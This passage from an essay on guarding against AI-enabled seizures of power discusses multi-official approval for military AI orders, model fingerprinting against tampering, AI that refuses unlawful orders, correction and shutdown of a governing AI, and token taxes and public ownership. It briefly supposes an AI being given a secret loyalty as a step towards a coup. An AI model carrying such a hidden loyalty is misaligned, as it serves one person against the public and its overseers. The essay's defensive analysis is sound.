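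Forethought proposes that orders to military AI go through several officers or need approval from several senior officials, possibly with judges able to veto them. Different teams would control different stages of an AI's development. Developers would record a digital fingerprint of each finished model, so others could check whether anyone had tampered with it.

These measures would make it harder for one person to seize control, but they wouldn't necessarily help the public. In the selectorate model, a ruler who needs ten key holders still spends almost nothing on public goods. Ordinary people would benefit more if the key holders answered to different groups of voters. For example, an order to use force inside the country might need approval from both the government and the largest opposition party. The two could still conspire against the voters, but each would have to trust the other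 not to expose the plot.

An AI that refused unlawful orders could protect people without giving anyone else control over it. Forethought recommends this but admits that laws are often ambiguous, and that some steps towards a coup, such as giving an AI a secret loyalty, may not be illegal. A ruler could also change the law first. In March 1933, the German parliament gave Hitler's government the power to make laws without it, after the Nazis had arrested or intimidated many of their opponents. An AI that obeyed whatever the law currently said might have enforced Hitler's decrees.

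Designers could make an AI refuse to violate certain basic rights even if the law changed. But they might define those rights badly, or the AI might misunderstand them, so someone would need to be able to correct it. Rost treats the ability to correct or shut down a governing AI as essential. However, anyone who can correct its mistakes may also be able to make it stop refusing. Requiring several independent institutions to approve any correction would reduce this danger but make real mistakes slower to fix.

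Public ownership would give people a share of what the machines earned. Norway's oil fund shows that this can work where the government answers to voters. Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor, Bill Walker, cut the payment roughly in half, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut the following year. His successor won election after promising to restore the full dividend, but the legislature didn't return to the old formula. Even a popular payment can shrink when politicians want the money for something else, and a ruler who didn't face elections could cancel it.

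Giving people shares in AI companies might be safer, because a government usually finds it harder to seize property than to cut a payment. But the shares would keep their value only as long as the courts and police were willing to protect them. Ownership helps most when the owners also govern. McGuire and Olson find that a majority that earns a large enough part of the country's market income has no reason to redistribute income from everyone else to itself. If most voters owned a good part of the machines, a government that answered to them would have an encompassing interest in the whole economy.

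Drago and Laine would spread control of AI as well as the money. In the short term, they want developers to build AI that makes workers more productive instead of replacing them. In the long term, they want everyone to have AI that serves them personally. This could preserve many centres of power, but it could give many people dangerous tools, so they also want stronger defences against AI-caused catastrophes. Forethought would share most capabilities widely but restrict military ones and have several government bodies oversee them.

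### What a tax on AI could do

Governments may need new taxes long before any ruler commands a superintelligence. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, cite a formula by the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most that taxes on work can raise as a share of national income:

(1 − α)/(1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the share of income that goes to owners of capital, and ε measures how strongly the taxable income from work responds to taxes. If ε is 0.5, taxes on work can raise up to 46 per cent of national income when owners of capital receive 40 per cent of it, but less than 10 per cent when they receive 90 per cent.

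Irwin and colleagues propose a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that language models read and write. The tax would be a percentage of what final customers pay for tokens, and businesses that use AI to make something else would be exempt. Each country would collect the tax on AI used there, so a country without its own AI companies would still get some revenue. The cloud companies that run the models would check how many tokens each AI company had sold.

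Such a tax could pay for welfare while jobs disappeared, but it would be free revenue, much like oil income, and wouldn't make a government depend on its citizens' work. The government would have some interest in people's spending, because it would collect the tax only when they bought AI services. But if it gave someone $110 to spend on them, it would get only $10 back, so it would have no financial reason to keep paying people who had no other income. Irwin and colleagues limit their proposal to a period when humans are still the main consumers and set aside the more extreme case in which AI both produces and consumes most things.

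A government would be unlikely to repeal a tax that supplied much of its revenue, but would find it much easier to break the promise to spend that revenue on the public.

### Making promises while rulers still need people

Irwin and colleagues want governments to pass such taxes while they still have an incentive to look after citizens. The same argument applies to all these proposals, because people can still strike, vote governments out and refuse to carry out orders. Once machines have replaced them, they will have much less to offer in exchange for protection. Acemoglu and Robinson make a similar argument about the vote, which is that workers who can threaten revolt only for a while should demand something that will last.

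The vote lasted partly because governments still needed workers and soldiers after granting it. Protections against a ruler with a superintelligence would have to last after he stopped needing anyone. Forethought mentions the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which the United States and Britain promised not to use atomic bombs against anyone else without each other's consent, as a model for sharing decisions between countries. By 1948 the United States had its own bombs and Britain, which badly needed American aid, gave up its veto. The veto existed only on paper, so it offered little protection once bargaining positions had changed. A veto that the superintelligence enforced would be much harder to take away.

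Forethought accepts that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards, but gives several reasons to adopt them early. A government can't rewrite its contracts with AI companies without the companies' agreement, and other powerful people would resist losing their share of control. Some leaders might seize power only if it were easy, so safeguards could stop them even if a more determined person could get around them. And as long as nobody knows who will be able to seize power, almost everyone has a selfish reason to make it difficult. That reason will weaken if one company or government pulls far ahead, because its leaders will know that the safeguards mainly restrict them.

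There are also good reasons to be cautious about acting early. Forethought is unsure which rules would work best, and strict ones could make AI less useful, which would give people an excuse to abandon the rules. A rule that is very hard to repeal will also be hard to fix if its designers made a mistake. Irwin and colleagues discuss the objections that a token tax could discourage innovation and that countries with leading AI companies might block it. They also say that most AI researchers expect AI to create new jobs and raise wages. If those researchers are right, governments could burden a useful industry to prevent a problem that would not have occurred anyway.

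These objections are stronger against some proposals than others. A tax that proves unnecessary costs money every year, but a legislature can lower it. Requiring several people to approve the domestic use of an automated army would do very little harm even if people kept their jobs, and it would be nearly impossible to introduce once one person controlled the army.
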